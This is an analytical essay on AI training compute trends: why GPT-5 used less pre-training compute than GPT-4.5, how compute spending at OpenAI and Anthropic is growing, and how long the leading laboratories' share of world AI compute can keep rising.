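A model with undisclosed training compute hasn't necessarily set a record. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

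Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. For most language models, pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In September 2024, new methods for "reasoning" models made additional post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimated that a developer could use these methods to cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance, for example by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

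OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, at a point when Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

The best models are therefore not always the largest. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its compute, although the largest training runs had been growing 5x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the largest models but did not clearly outperform its best rivals.

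GPT-5 also shows a weakness in estimating compute from benchmark scores. If analysts match a reasoning model to older models with similar scores, they could overestimate its compute by up to about a factor of ten. That error would raise the measured frontier or median, depending on the model.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing at perhaps 10x every four months, so it could go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training would mean scaling up the whole training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

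The *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, fits that prediction. It is one of the few public compute figures for a leading model of 2026. If it is correct, GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much training compute as Grok 4 and nearly five times as much as GPT-4.5, and the largest known training run would have grown about 3.5x a year since GPT-3. If the largest run had grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by autumn 2026, so either frontier growth has slowed or someone has trained a larger model without publishing its compute.

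If GPT-6 Astra is the largest model of 2026 and the year's median is about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the 2025 median, the gap will stay at a factor of 120. A higher median would narrow it.

### Spending in dollars and computing power

Company accounts provide evidence about the frontier even when developers don't disclose details of individual models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI (November 2026), estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

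Anthropic's growth has recently been faster than its average. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a report on the company's stock-market filing, gives an increase of 382%, to 4.8 times the level in the third quarter of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure as the total for the first half of the year, less than Anthropic spent in the following three months.

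The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's growth rate is slightly higher and OpenAI's is lower, but both are measured in dollars rather than computing power, so comparing them with the world rate is misleading.

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in roughly the mix that Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed) in those two years, or about 4.1x a year. The world's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share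 was growing.

Falling prices explain most of the difference between 3x in dollars and 4.1x in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives

3 × 1.49 = 4.5

which is close to the growth that the power figures imply.

The same conversion would put Anthropic at 6x a year, but that is probably too high. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the filing, Anthropic said this costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price is twice as high, and Anthropic bought none a year earlier, its spending at constant prices rose 3.6x instead of 4.8x. Rental prices for AI chips have also risen by about 30% in 2026, so better chips don't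 necessarily make compute cheaper for a company that rents.

The 3.3x rate for the world is also out of date, because it includes a surge in 2023. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x that year and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, since recent chips make up most of it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* already puts the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6x.

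Spending by the large cloud companies supports the lower figure. Their capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7x growth by a 1.49x annual gain in compute per dollar gives 2.5x annual growth in compute. If compute is growing about 4x a year at the leading laboratories and 2.5x worldwide, the laboratories' share of the world's compute is growing about 1.6x a year.

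### The leading laboratories' share

Even so, the leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for five of them with its main estimate of the world total, which is 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
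| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five laboratories had about 38% of the world total. That total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter. A delay of two quarters would cut the total to about 12 million and raise the laboratories' share to about half. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out compute that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for the cloud companies' own customers. Including it might add about 25% to each estimate.

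Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it runs recommendation systems or serves Google's cloud customers. Only OpenAI has published a series of figures long enough to measure growth directly, so there is no comparable evidence that compute at Google DeepMind or Meta's laboratory has grown 4x a year.

### From total compute to a single training run

A laboratory's compute also covers experiments and inference, the running of finished models for users. The compute of its largest training run is

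C = K × r × s

where K is the laboratory's total compute for the year, r is the share that goes to research and development, and s is the share of research and development that goes to that run. C grows as fast as K only if r × s stays constant.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, down from a higher share in 2024. Its spending on research compute rose 1.8x, from about $5 billion to $9 billion, while its computing capacity quadrupled. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although its total development probably used more.

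Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for inference. A single year of data can't show whether the split is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly report how they allocate compute, which would help fill this gap.

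The largest run could still grow faster than total compute for a while, because it uses only a small share of that total. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training. At a third of that speed, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would deliver about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would use less than 3% of that compute.

Data centres are also large enough for a training run on trend. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis and the largest known, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Training there for 100 days at a third of peak speed would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level the 5x trend from Grok 4 would reach in autumn 2026. However, SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3x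 a year, not counting gains in chip efficiency.

If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run has grown less than 3x a year since GPT-4.5. That is slower than the growth in OpenAI's total compute and only slightly faster than the growth in the world's total. Based on spending alone, one would have expected the frontier to pull away much faster.

### World capacity and the typical developer

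World capacity is a poor proxy for the budget behind a median notable model, because the developer's own money and plans limit such a run much more than the global supply of chips does. The median notable model in 2025 used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could train it in two weeks on 10,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed, and those chips are less than 0.1% of the world's stock.

World capacity also includes the leading laboratories. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute in a year while the total grows 2.5x. Everyone else's compute then grows only

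(2.5 − 0.2 × 4) / 0.8 = 2.1x

More developers may also be sharing the remaining compute. Both effects make the typical developer's compute grow more slowly than the world's, so comparing the laboratories with the world total could understate how fast the gap between them and the typical developer is growing. But a developer with a small share of the remaining compute can quickly increase its training runs by renting more chips. Median training compute rose 44-fold in 2024, far more than any measure of capacity.

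### How long the difference can last

A group of companies can outgrow the world's computing capacity only until it uses all of it. If its share starts at p, its compute grows f a year and the world's grows w, that takes

years = log(1/p) / log(f/w)

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their combined share doubles in about 2.5 years and passes 80% within five. The table shows when it would reach 100%, and what happens if the world's compute grows only 2.5x a year or if all five laboratories grow theirs 4x.

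| Group growing 4x a year | Starting share | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| All five laboratories | 38% | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |

Counting from the end of 2025, these dates run from early 2028 to mid-2031. In practice, growth would slow before then, because other companies also need chips and would bid up the price.

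Financing seems unlikely to be the first limit on the laboratories' compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was probably not the immediate obstacle. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, though its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter.

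Supply is the harder limit. Once the laboratories use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing 4x a year only if total capacity does too. With chips improving 1.49x a year, capital expenditure would have to grow 2.7x a year, and it now grows about 1.7x. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending then grew 2.7x a year, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

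OpenAI and Anthropic can also pull only so far ahead by increasing their share of compute, because it cannot exceed 100%. From 20%, it can rise at most fivefold. Their compute relative to everyone else's could grow more, since going from a 20% share to 80% would raise the ratio from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a 16-fold increase. But the measured gap between the largest and the median model fell 58-fold in 2024 and rose tenfold in 2025, mostly because of which models developers chose to train. Those choices could still outweigh several years of faster growth in the leading laboratories' compute.
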